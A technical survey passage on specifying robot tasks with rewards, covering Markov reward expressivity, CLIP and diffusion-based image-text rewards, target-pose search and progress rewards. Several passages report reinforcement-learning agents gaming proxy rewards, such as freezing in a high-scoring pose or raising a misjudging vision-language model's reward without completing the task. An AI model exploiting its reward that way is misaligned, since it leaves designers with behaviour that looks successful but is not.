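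A reward machine can also reward continuing movement without describing a gait. In *Reward Machines* (2020), a simulated cheetah-like robot got 1,000 points for every lap it completed, and the machine looped with no final state. With the most successful method, the robot averaged nine laps by the end of training. Any way of completing a lap would have earned the same points, apart from a penalty on control effort.

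### Tasks that no reward on current states can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step (the state, and perhaps the action and the next state). Whether a task has a suitable Markov reward depends on what the designer includes in the state. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. This reward isn't Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but adding a variable for whether an order is outstanding makes it Markov.

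*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) showed how to automate this repair. The designer writes the reward using temporal logic formulas that refer to the past, and an algorithm constructs an equivalent problem, with more states, in which the reward is Markov. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) automated the repair by adding true-or-false variables to the state description.

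Their method can express a simple form of walking. Let p mean "the right foot is in front" and q mean "the left foot is in front". The designer wants to pay the robot for putting its right foot in front, but only if the left foot has been in front since the last time. One extra variable, m, is enough:

- m is true now if q is true now, or if m was true at the previous step and p is false now.
- The robot gets a reward if p is true now and m was true at the previous step.

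A robot that freezes with its right foot in front gets at most one reward, because m becomes false and stays false. The new value of m depends only on its old value and the current state, so the problem is Markov when m is included in the state. However, each extra true-or-false variable can double the number of states. More recently, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) used reward machines in a similar way for objectives about behaviour that never ends.

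If the designer can't enlarge the state, some tasks can't be specified with a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that no Markov reward works for at least one task in some environment. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's coordinates. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), but no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

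Another of their examples has two states, A and B, and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. It is easiest to see why this fails if the agent alternates between A and B whatever it does. Its return is then the sum of one part that depends on its choice in A and another that depends on its choice in B. Let V₁₂ be the return from choosing action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and so on. Then

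V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because both sides add up the same four parts. If V₁₂ and V₂₁ are both equal to the highest possible return, V₁₁ and V₂₂ must equal it too, so the two unacceptable policies are also optimal. The sum doesn't record which choices went together, much as a sum of frame scores doesn't record which frame followed which.

Abel and colleagues also found that such tasks aren't rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the proportion without one tended to grow as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

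*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task. This is too strong because, in an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving 1 point for each acceptable action and 0 for any other.

The theorem doesn't explain why a humanoid would freeze, since the hand-written walking reward is Markov too. A later result gets closer to the problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences between histories, partly because defining tasks by policies can make a goal depend on outcomes that never occur. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some reward always fits them, but it may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward fits them exactly when they also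 satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. The value u of a history that begins with experience t and continues with h then has the form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the discount γ(t) can vary from one experience to another.

This gives a short proof that single frames can't specify walking. Treat each frame as the whole of an experience, and let R be a frame with the right foot forward and L a frame with the left foot forward. A designer who wants walking has no reason to prefer one of these frames by itself, so u(R) = u(L). But the designer does prefer R followed by L, which contains a step, to R followed by R, which doesn't. The formula rules this out:

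u(R, L) = r(R) + γ(R)u(L) = r(R) + γ(R)u(R) = u(R, R)

The equality holds for every choice of reward and discount. It need not hold if the experience also includes velocity or a bit of memory, because the second R is then a different experience from the first.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives such conditions for sets of acceptable policies. Miura also shows that a designer can express much more by using several rewards at once, since every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it.

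Separate totals would help with still images too. A designer could keep one total for each of the four phases of a stride and require the humanoid to spend at least a fifth of the episode in each. A humanoid frozen in one pose would fail, but one that walked backwards would pass, as would one that held one pose from each phase in turn for a quarter of the episode.

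## Scoring a pose from one image

Under a single-frame reward, the best policy is to find the highest-scoring pose and stay in it. This makes the reward unsuitable for teaching a robot to walk, but it works for kneeling as long as the highest-scoring frames show the robot kneeling.

### From frames to a trained policy

Rocamonde and colleagues tested this with the simplest reward available, the CLIP score of the current frame. The program first stores the humanoid's steps without rewards, then renders and scores them in batches of 3,200. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, updates the policy from a random sample of stored steps. It can learn from old experience, so the rewards can arrive late.

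The researchers did no prompt engineering. They used the first wording they tried for each task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

### What a baseline prompt removes

A frame of the humanoid kneeling fits that prompt partly because it contains a humanoid robot, but so does every other frame. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction that uses a second prompt, "a humanoid robot", to describe the scene without the goal. Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the frame, all rescaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on L closest to s. The reward is

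R(s) = 1 − ½‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 this is 1 − ½‖s − g‖², which works out to s · g, the ordinary cosine similarity.

The effect of other values is easier to see after splitting the distance from s to g into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. Let d be the distance from s to the line, and let t give the position of proj(s) on the line, with t = 0 at b and t = 1 at g. Then

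R(s) = 1 − ½[(1 − t)²‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)²d²]

Raising α shrinks the penalty for d, and at α = 1 the penalty is gone. The projection therefore removes whatever in the frame has nothing to do with the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling". A little algebra gives

t = ½ + (s · g − s · b) / (2(1 − g · b))

so at full strength the reward depends only on how much better the frame fits the goal prompt than the baseline prompt.

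In an invented example, g · b is 0.9. A dim frame of the robot kneeling scores 0.30 on the goal prompt and 0.27 on the baseline, while a clear frame of it standing scores 0.31 and 0.30. The plain score ranks the standing frame higher. With α = 1, t is 0.65 for the kneeling frame and 0.55 for the standing one, so the kneeling frame gets the higher reward.

The projection can also discard useful information, because the visual evidence of kneeling may not all lie along one line. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat α as a tunable setting, and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. Their main humanoid results use α = 0, which turns the projection off. On the three tasks where the agent did poorly without the projection, α = 0.2 made little difference and larger values made performance worse.

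### Eight poses

There is no formula for deciding whether a humanoid is in the lotus position, so a person had to judge. For each of eight tasks, the researchers trained with four random seeds, picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward, and recorded 100 trajectories of 100 steps each. A single rater, one of the authors, estimated the fraction of each trajectory the robot spent in the right pose, to the nearest quarter. A trajectory counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the steps. The criteria for each pose were fairly strict. For example, kneeling required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance, and hands that merely touched didn't count as crossed arms.

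The robot succeeded in every trajectory on five tasks: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the side splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trajectories, but never succeeded in standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

In 2023 this was a striking result for a reward written in one sentence. But all 100 trajectories for a task came from a single policy, the best of the four seeds by CLIP reward. A rate of 100% shows that this policy performed reliably, but not how often training produces such a policy. The robot also didn't have to hold a pose for long. If the simulator used its default step length, 50 steps is three quarters of a second.

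The failures probably have different causes. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. If so, a better image score wouldn't help. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers think CLIP couldn't tell either pose from it. A robot with its arms at its sides would then get nearly all the available reward. Fu and colleagues call scores like this "fuzzy" because they capture the coarse meaning of a sentence but get details wrong.

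In further tests on kneeling, success depended heavily on how the scene was rendered. The success rate was 36% in the original environment. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised it to 91%, and also using a fixed camera pointing slightly downward raised it to 100%. The researchers didn't report results for the new camera with the old colours, so the camera's separate contribution is unclear. It makes sense that colour mattered, because the model learned from internet images, few of which look like a default physics simulator.

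Model size mattered even more. The robot knelt in 100% of trajectories with the largest of four CLIP models, ViT-bigG-14, and in none with the other three.

### Checking the reward frame by frame

Another advantage of poses is that a person can check the reward without training an agent. Someone labels still frames as kneeling or not kneeling, and the researchers check whether the kneeling frames score higher. For walking, the person would have to watch clips instead.

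Rocamonde and colleagues turned such labels into a number with EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare two reward functions. It first strips from each reward any bonus of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), the kind that can't change which policy is best. It then takes the correlation ρ between what is left of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

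D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree apart from scale, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In general, the stripping requires averages over actions and over the states they lead to. For a reward that depends only on the state the agent reaches, most of those terms cancel and leave the reward minus a constant, which has no effect on a correlation. If the true reward is 1 when the robot is in the pose and 0 otherwise, the correlation becomes

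ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ

Here p is the share of frames that show the pose, m₁ and m₀ are the average image-text scores of frames with and without it, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose half the frames show kneeling, the average scores are 0.30 with kneeling and 0.27 without, and σ is 0.02. Then ρ is 0.75 and the distance is about 0.35.

For the four CLIP models, this distance shrank steadily as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest. One likely reason is that a correlation averages over all the frames, whereas training favours the highest-scoring ones. If a single frame of the robot toppling scored higher than each of a thousand frames of it kneeling, ρ would hardly change, but the agent would learn to topple. Rocamonde and colleagues write that the quality of the best policy "depends entirely" on the correlation,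 which is too strong for the same reason.

Another weakness is that the frames came from a training run with the largest model, so they may not include any odd poses that agents adopted when training with smaller models. An author also labelled the frames.

### When movement is only a means

Some tasks require movement even though the prompt describes only the final position. Rocamonde and colleagues tested one such task, MountainCar, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the slope and must rock back and forth to build up speed. Their prompt was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". The score depends on the car's position in the image and gives no direct reward for rocking.

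The trained car reached the flag every time with a realistic mountain texture and most values of α. Training failed with the original, very plain graphics because, although the highest score was still in roughly the right place, the scores along the way were too uneven to guide learning.

The car has to move away from the flag before it can reach it, which may lower its reward for a while. The discount factor for this task was 0.9999, so a reward 1,000 steps away still counted for about 90% of an immediate one. With the humanoid's 0.95, even a reward 100 steps away would count for less than 1%, and moving away first might not have been worthwhile.

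The researchers also changed the environment so that the car stayed at the flag once it got there. They did this to stop later movements from affecting the return, but it also guaranteed that the car could hold the highest-scoring position. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, they let episodes continue after the pole fell. Otherwise the agent would have learned to balance the pole from any positive reward, even a meaningless one, because longer episodes earn more.

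A designer could likewise train a humanoid to reach a door by scoring it for being there, as long as the designer didn't mind how it travelled.

### Rewards from an image generator

Luo, He and colleagues replaced CLIP with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from captions. Diffusion models are trained to predict the random noise that was added to an image, with or without a caption to guide them. The method, TADPoLe, computes a reward from these predictions without generating an image.

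After each action, the program renders the new frame and adds random noise ε₀. The model then predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt, giving e₁, and once without it, giving e₀. The reward has two parts:

r_align = ‖e₁ − e₀‖²

r_rec = ‖e₀ − ε₀‖² − ‖e₁ − ε₀‖²

The alignment term, r_align, measures how much the prompt changes the prediction. The words "a person kneeling" should change it more if the model can detect something like a kneeling person under the noise. The reconstruction term, r_rec, measures whether that change improved the prediction.

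A two-pixel image shows why the reconstruction term is useful. Suppose the true noise is (1, 0) and the model predicts (0.6, 0.3) without the prompt. If the prompt moves the prediction to (0.9, 0.1), the alignment term is 0.13 and the reconstruction term is 0.23. If the prompt moves the prediction to (0.3, 0.5), the alignment term is still 0.13, but the reconstruction term is −0.49 because the prediction is now further from the true noise, and so from what the image shows.

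The full reward is

r = symlog(2000 r_align) + symlog(200 r_rec)

where symlog(x) is ln(1 + |x|) with the sign of x, which compresses large values. The amount of noise also matters. With too little, the model can recover the image without the prompt, and with too much, no trace of the pose is left. Luo, He and colleagues used levels between 400 and 500 on Stable Diffusion's scale of 1,000.

The TADPoLe reward still scores single frames, and "Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning" switnches to a video model for walking. For standing, it compares policies using a hand-written reward that measures how upright the robot is. Policies trained directly on that reward averaged 287.7 over 300-step episodes, compared with 254.4 for TADPoLe and 247.1 for the CLIP reward. The gap between TADPoLe and CLIP is smaller than the variation between runs.

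For poses without a hand-written reward, 25 people recruited online watched one video from each method and said whether it matched the prompt.

| Prompt | CLIP reward | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 52% | 60% |
| "a person doing splits" | 64% | 84% |
| "a person kneeling" | 48% | 64% |
| "a dog standing" | 16% | 84% |

Luo, He and colleagues counted a majority of votes as success, so CLIP failed at kneeling by one vote, with 12 out of 25. The difference on the dog, 4 votes against 21, is much harder to dismiss, although each figure comes from one video of one policy.

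The 48% for kneeling is far below the 100% that Rocamonde and colleagues reported with the same size of CLIP model, but the two experiments used different humanoids, learning algorithms and prompts. Rocamonde and colleagues also picked the best saved policy, whereas Luo, He and colleagues used the last one and gave their raters no written criteria. Each number could therefore be accurate for its own experiment.

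People can also disagree about what the goal sentence requires. TADPoLe's humanoid first knelt on all fours and by the end of training was kneeling on one knee. Most of the raters accepted the final pose, but it would have failed Rocamonde and colleagues' test, which required both knees on the floor.

A robot trained with TADPoLe also learned to stand with its hands on its hips, the pose that training with CLIP had produced only 64% of the time. It could stand after 1.5 million steps and had its hands in place by 2 million. Luo, He and colleagues checked this by eye and give no success rate, so the result is encouraging but not a measured improvement over CLIP. They also warn that the reward may depend mainly on the noun in a prompt, in which case a robot could score well just by standing and looking like a person. Because the program draws fresh noise at every step, the same prompt can produce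 quite different policies in different runs.

The results for a robot arm were less favourable. On 12 tasks such as opening a door or a drawer, agents that received only a success signal completed the task 50.6% of the time on average. Adding TADPoLe's reward lowered this to 42.2%, and adding the CLIP reward lowered it to 20.8%. Scoring images throughout the task therefore did harm on average, even though the goals, such as an open drawer, are easy to show in a picture. TADPoLe did help with opening a door, which the robot managed in 40% of attempts, compared with none using the success signal alone.

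### What can still go wrong

A pose is easier to score than a gait, but the scoring model still has to interpret the image correctly. Recent tests suggest that current models often can't do this in much detail.

Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, tested CLIP-type models on 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, and walking or running. With plain prompts, the two better models separated sitting from walking or running with 91% and 94% accuracy. When they also had to recognise standing, accuracy fell to about 70%. Adding a third option should lower accuracy somewhat, but standing and walking are also the hardest pair to tell apart in a still image. More detailed prompts made both models worse. One model's accuracy fell from 69% to 55% when the prompt for walking became "a person mid-stride with one foot off the ground" and the other prompts gained similar detail. *Vision-Language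 Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), however, reports that more specific prompts gave better rewards for a task of opening apps on a phone, so it seems safest to test the wording on labelled frames.

Large chat-style models can answer questions about a picture instead of returning a similarity score. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) showed several such models still frames of people exercising and asked, for example, whether the hip was higher or lower than the knee. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most capable model, scored 0.60 where guessing would score 0.43, and the others scored between 0.45 and 0.47. Gemini did much better at comparing two frames, choosing correctly 80% of the time. That figure is more relevant for a reward, which only has to rank frames, though the test left out borderline cases. When asked which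 of two exercise videos showed the better execution, Gemini was right only 51% or 52% of the time. The questions about videos were different and probably harder, so this isn't a clean comparison of stills and motion.

Monte e Freitas and colleagues also found that the models tended to label an exercise correct when it wasn't. One model's reasoning was "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." A reward function with this bias would give a robot the maximum score for a pose that was roughly right.

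Vision-language models are particularly weak at judging joint angles and telling left from right. In *HandVQA* (2026), which tests models on pictures of hands, two models without extra training tended to answer that joints were "close" whatever the picture showed. Further training generally raised accuracy on distances and relative positions above 80%, but accuracy on joint angles mostly stayed below 70%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on pictures of birds. 17 of them did no better than chance at saying which side a body part was on, even when they had named the part correctly. These results may not carry over to humanoids, but a designer who wants the left hand raised should probably check that the model can tell left from right.

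The camera angle may also hide the relevant part of the pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues added CLIP scores to the hand-written rewards for five static humanoid tasks. The average return rose on standing and two balancing tasks, but fell on both tasks that involved sitting on a chair, from 822 to 294 on the easier one. Some of these changes may be noise, because each task had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. The camera angle may be one reason for the lower returns on sitting. On the harder sitting task, their own method, which scores videos, got 659 and 724 with cameras at the robot's sides, but 528 and 452 with cameras in front and behind, where the distance to the chair is hard to see. For standing, all four cameras worked about equally well.

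Training makes any such mistake more serious, because the agent learns to do whatever scores highest. Even so, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports that agents trained only on image-text rewards also improved on the true reward, with no reward hacking seen within the training budget. But *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that rewards for things the agent hadn't done slowed learning considerably, and did more harm than giving no reward for following instructions.

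Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found a complete failure of this kind with a more recent model, Qwen3-VL. They used it to judge whether a robot arm had fitted a nut onto a peg, and it often classified the attempt as a success while the arm was still picking the nut up. The reward from the model rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

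To fix this, Gumbsch and colleagues had another model rewrite the instruction and test each version on a few recorded demonstrations. The test gave 100 times as much weight to rejecting failures as to recognising successes, so an instruction that made the model always answer "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. They had to restart the search several times to avoid getting stuck on such instructions. The rewritten instructions gave fewer false positives and better policies. But someone has to record the demonstrations and mark where each one succeeds, which is part of the work a one-sentence description was supposed to save.

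## Choosing one target frame and reaching it

A designer can catch some of a scoring model's mistakes early by choosing the target frame before the agent acts. An agent that learns directly from image-text scores also ends up aiming for one frame, the best-scoring one it has reached and held, but nobody sees that frame until training is over.

Cachet and colleagues made the choice a separate step. They search for the configuration whose picture best fits the sentence, without running any policy. They then give it to a policy that has already learned to move the humanoid into whatever configuration it receives. If S(q) is the image-text score for a picture of configuration q, the two approaches are:

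- **Implicit selection:** find the policy with the highest return when S(q) is the reward at every step.
- **Explicit selection:** find the configuration q\* with the highest S(q), then take actions that bring the humanoid close to q\*.

### Searching for a pose

Cachet and colleagues gave the humanoid feet, so that it could balance in more poses, and put a small blue cube beside it. Each configuration of this scene is a list of 31 numbers. The embedding of a picture doesn't depend on the sentence, so they could compute embeddings in advance for 2.5 million configurations. Building this collection took about 64 hours, but comparing a new sentence with all of it takes 15 milliseconds.

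The search can only find poses that are in the collection, so the collection needs to be varied. The researchers started with 500,000 configurations from a humanoid moving at random, then repeatedly adjusted batches of them to make their embeddings less alike. The best matches averaged 0.626 in this collection and 0.613 in one of the same size made only from random movement, a small difference that had a large effect on the final results.

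The next step adjusts the 256 best matches to fit the sentence better. The exact score is a poor guide for this because it jitters. In one test, turning the joints by less than a degree took the score over at least seven separate peaks. Cachet and colleagues therefore trained a small network, which they call a distilled model, to predict the embedding directly from the 31 numbers. It gives smoother scores and is about 40,000 times faster than rendering and encoding the pictures. Each adjustment is

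q ← P(q + α∇[f̂(q) · w])

where f̂(q) is the predicted embedding, w is the embedding of the sentence, ∇ gives the direction in which their match improves fastest, and α is the step size. P separates any body parts that have ended up inside each other. After 80 adjustments, the full vision-language model scores all 256 results and picks the best.

The adjustments and the final choice raised the average score from 0.6265 to 0.6343. Four other vision-language models also scored the final poses higher on average, so the gain didn't come only from quirks of the model used in the search. The whole search takes about 24 seconds.

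All of this depends on looking at the pose from more than one side. Poses that the researchers found using only a front camera scored 0.626 from the front but 0.584 from 45 degrees to the left. When they averaged the scores from three cameras, the poses they found scored 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left. The side views revealed three kinds of mistake:

- In a yoga pose, one leg was out of place but hidden behind the body.
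- For "holding a blue box", the humanoid and the cube looked close together from the front but were far apart.
- A boxing stance that looked fine from the front was about to topple over.

Using three views also made the targets more stable. The score doesn't measure balance, but poses that are about to fall often look wrong from the side.

### Reaching the pose

The policy that moves the humanoid never sees a sentence. During training it receives random targets from the collection, and its reward at each step is the distance it closes:

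r = ‖q_now − q\*‖ − ‖q_next − q\*‖

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A reward for changes in a score can't specify a task over an endless run, but these episodes end after 100 steps, so the total still depends on the final distance. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, the final distance has about 91% of the weight and the distances along the way share the other 9%.

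The policy therefore gains little by reaching the target pose early. The average image-text score rose sharply between steps 85 and 95, and Cachet and colleagues suggest that the humanoid was waiting in a stable pose near a difficult target and moving into the target at the last moment. That is fine if the task is only to reach a pose, but someone who asks a robot to kneel usually wants it to stay kneeling.

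This agent was compared with two multi-task agents, which received the sentence itself and learned from changes in its image-text score. Each multi-task agent trained on a different half of the 256 tasks and was tested on the other half. The agent with a chosen target got a higher return than the multi-task agents on 205 of the 256 tasks, but on only 120 when its targets came from the collection made by random movement.

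The agent with a chosen target has an advantage on new sentences, but it won only 94 times out of 256 against the multi-task agents on tasks they had trained on, and 83 times against separate policies trained for each task. A separate policy takes 35 minutes to train, so training one for each of the 256 tasks would take about 149 hours. The goal-reaching policy also took 149 hours to train, but it needs no further training for additional tasks.

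All these comparisons use the vision-language model's own scores, so a win means only that the model scored the result higher, and a person might still have rejected it. On many cube tasks, the researchers found that neither kind of agent did anything a human observer would call satisfactory.

Splitting the job in two does make such failures easier to diagnose:

- For "holding a blue box with its arms", the target was reasonable, but the policy hadn't learned to pick up the cube.
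- For two tasks that involved sitting or lying on the floor, the model mistook the horizon for something solid, and the targets showed the humanoid floating in the air. The policy did surprisingly well at reaching them by jumping.
- For "pulling an imaginary bow and arrow", the model seems to have taken the cube for a quiver. The target required the humanoid to lift the cube into place, which it couldn't do.

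More training might fix the first of these. The floating targets need a better choice of picture, perhaps with cameras at different heights. With a single policy trained on image-text scores, all three would show up only as low scores or odd behaviour.

A designer can also look at the target before the robot moves, which is useful because the highest-scoring picture isn't always the best one. For the tree pose in yoga, the 21 highest-scoring pictures included several real variants of the pose, and people often preferred one of the others to the top picture. The designer could choose among them by appearance or by how easily the robot could reach each pose.

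Distance to a target is also a much smoother reward than an image-text score, which probably makes learning easier. But a pose close to the target may still look wrong. The floating poses scored well only when the legs lined up with the horizon, and even a slight misalignment lost much of the score.

### "Walking" as a single pose

The 256 tasks include "walking", "walking like an Egyptian", "running" and "jumping", although the method rules out juggling and cycling. Cachet and colleagues had asked ChatGPT to describe static scenes, so "walking" here means whatever a photograph of someone walking would show. The search returns one configuration for each task, and the appendix shows the results as still front views.

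Any configuration the search picks leaves out velocities and the next pose. Its 31 numbers include the humanoid's height and the cube's position relative to the humanoid, but not the humanoid's location on the floor. A humanoid that moves into the target pose and freezes gets more reward than one that walks around and reaches the same configuration on the last step, because it spends more time near the target.

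"Walking like an Egyptian" loses less, because a still picture can show the bent arms that distinguish it from ordinary walking. The same is true of "walking with both arms in the air". In both cases, the picture captures the position of the arms but not the walking.

The policy did learn to move around. For some targets, such as a plank, the cube had to be out of sight, so the humanoid got into position and then tried to move away from the cube. It moved quickly when upright but could only jitter along on the floor. A target configuration can make the humanoid travel only by specifying where the cube should end up, and nothing in the description "walking" would lead the search to specify that.

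The evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem either. Both main measures, the return and the best score in an episode, are based on still images, so a humanoid frozen in mid-stride could count as a success.

### Other ways to get a target picture

Cachet and colleagues need a simulator that can put the robot in any pose and render it. Other researchers have produced the target with a neural network instead.

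In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to push pucks around a table. One network learned to compress camera images into short lists of numbers. A low-level policy learned to change the scene so that its list matched a target list, with a reward based on the distance between the two. A high-level policy read an instruction, such as "move blue puck onto landmark", and produced the target list, which the first network could turn back into a picture.

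This agent placed the pucks more accurately than three alternatives, two of which received the exact positions of the objects. But it learned what the instructions meant from a reward based on the pucks' distance from their correct positions, so someone had to define the correct result for every instruction. The high-level policy set a new target every ten steps, and a series of targets could in principle describe a gait. The experiments didn't test this, since every instruction specified where a puck or the arm should end up.

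In *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to edit pictures of the robot's surroundings into goal pictures. For wiping a table, the generator removed the stains. The researchers made 1,024 goal pictures for each task and trained a classifier to distinguish them from the robot's recent frames. The reward increased with the classifier's confidence that a new frame was a goal picture.

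They compared this with three other rewards on simulated tasks: the CLIP score, the same classifier trained on pictures from a simpler editing tool, and the same classifier trained on correct goal pictures made by hand.

| Task | CLIP score | Simpler editing tool | Gao and colleagues | Correct goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping: stain patches removed | 0.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Turning a light green: success rate | 10.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 93.3% |
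| Pushing a cube to a mark: success rate | 12.5% | 3.3% | 27.9% | 30.0% |

In the pushing task, the agent succeeded only 30% of the time even with correct pictures, so most of the remaining difficulty was in learning to reach the goal. The result for the light task is less certain because it varied widely between runs.

Wiping is an activity, like walking, but it worked here because people usually wipe a table to get it clean, and a picture can show a clean table. For this purpose, the picture doesn't need to show how to wipe. Walking leaves no comparable result unless the goal is to arrive somewhere.

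Generated pictures can also show things the robot can't do. When Gao and colleagues asked for a picture of a robot arm picking up a bottle, the generator stretched the arm instead of bending its joints. It also placed objects poorly when given only a description, so for the pushing task a person had to draw a box where the cube should go. Searching through simulated configurations avoids stretched arms, but it can still produce impossible targets, such as the floating humanoids.

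A target picture doesn't have to match the robot's surroundings. *Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) describes an agent in the video game Minecraft that receives a picture of, say, a marked cow from a different game world and has to find another cow in its own. The agent learned by imitating human players and succeeded in 39.0% to 47.5% of attempts on three kinds of task, about twice the rate of the best alternative or slightly more. The picture specifies only the object, and a separate input specifies whether to mine, hunt or place blocks.

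### The best frame of a generated video

A generated video contains many possible targets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, generate a video of a task and use CLIP to choose the frame that best fits the description:

I\* = argmaxᵢ cos(text embedding of the description, image embedding of frame i)

"Argmax" means the frame with the highest score. The comparison is the same as in a single-frame reward, but the program makes it once, over the frames of one video, and keeps the highest-scoring frame as the target.

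CLIP can rank the wrong frame first. In a generated video of a robot picking up an apple, the top-ranked frame showed the gripper before it had fully grasped the apple, and the second-ranked frame showed a successful grasp.

Wang and colleagues don't rely on this frame alone. Their reward is

r = α r_video + β r_frame + r_env

The term r_video compares 16 frames of the agent's behaviour with 16 frames of the generated video, so the target includes a sequence. The term r_frame estimates how often the agent will be in the target state in future, given its current state and action, with later visits counting for less. The term r_env is the environment's ordinary reward. The program adds r_video and r_frame only once every 128 steps.

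On a task that requires a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the full method scored 782, compared with 640 for the environment's reward alone. With a random frame as the target, the method scored 663. Choosing the frame therefore seems to have helped, but the full method's scores had a standard deviation of 110, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

This is an improvement on a walking task, but it doesn't show that one frame can specify walking, because the environment's reward already favoured walking. By itself, r_frame would favour holding the target pose if the robot can.

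### Rewards for progress

A target picture shows where to finish but not how to get there, so researchers have also trained models to judge how far along a robot is. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, trained a model on about 90,000 video clips of people doing kitchen tasks. They treated the last frame of each clip as the goal and trained the model so that frames generally became more similar to the goal as the clip went on. They also trained it to match the last frame with the clip's description, so that either a picture or a sentence could serve as the goal. The reward is the gain in similarity at each step:

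r = S(next frame, goal) − S(current frame, goal)

This can give useful feedback during a task. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the model's estimate got worse when the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward by having a planner choose actions that increased it. With the reward model fine-tuned on data from the test environments, the planner succeeded on 20.0% of tasks in a simulated kitchen and 55.2% in a second set of manipulation tasks. With a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data using CLIP's usual method, it succeeded on 3.2% and 30.7%. That method matches only the last frame with the text and left the scores of earlier frames uneven. Learning from the order of the frames therefore helped considerably on tasks that have an end.

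It wouldn't help with walking. Without discounting, only the first and last frames affect the total, as with the distance reward. If the camera follows the robot, taking any number of full strides and returning to the same pose earns zero, the same as standing still. The robot can gain only by finishing in a pose closer to the goal than its starting pose, which it can do without taking a full stride.

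*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress more directly, as t/T at frame t of a skilled demonstration with T frames, so it rises steadily from about 0% to 100%. The paper's method, GVL, asks a general-purpose vision-language model to estimate this percentage for each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and identifies only the first, so that the model has to use the content of each frame.

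GVL's score measures how closely its estimates recover the original order, on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored 0.74 on one large set of robot demonstrations. On 250 harder tasks for two-armed robots, its median score was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 when the model also saw one worked example.

For walking, "percent complete" depends on where someone cut the video. If a robot takes one stride a second and a ten-second clip starts with its right foot forward, frames with the right foot forward appear at 0%, 10% and so on up to 90%, an average of 45%. Frames with the left foot forward appear at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an average of 50%. A model trained to predict progress from single frames would output roughly these averages, so it would score the left foot slightly higher. If the clip started and ended half a second later, it would score the right foot higher.

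A model that sees the whole history could count the strides instead, but it would need to know how many remain, and a robot told only to walk isn't given that number.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is best suited to "a-periodic tasks", and that wiping or stirring may be difficult. They also use the measure to filter failed attempts out of training data, partly because failures often contain many similar-looking frames. Good walking also produces many similar-looking frames, so the filter might well discard it.

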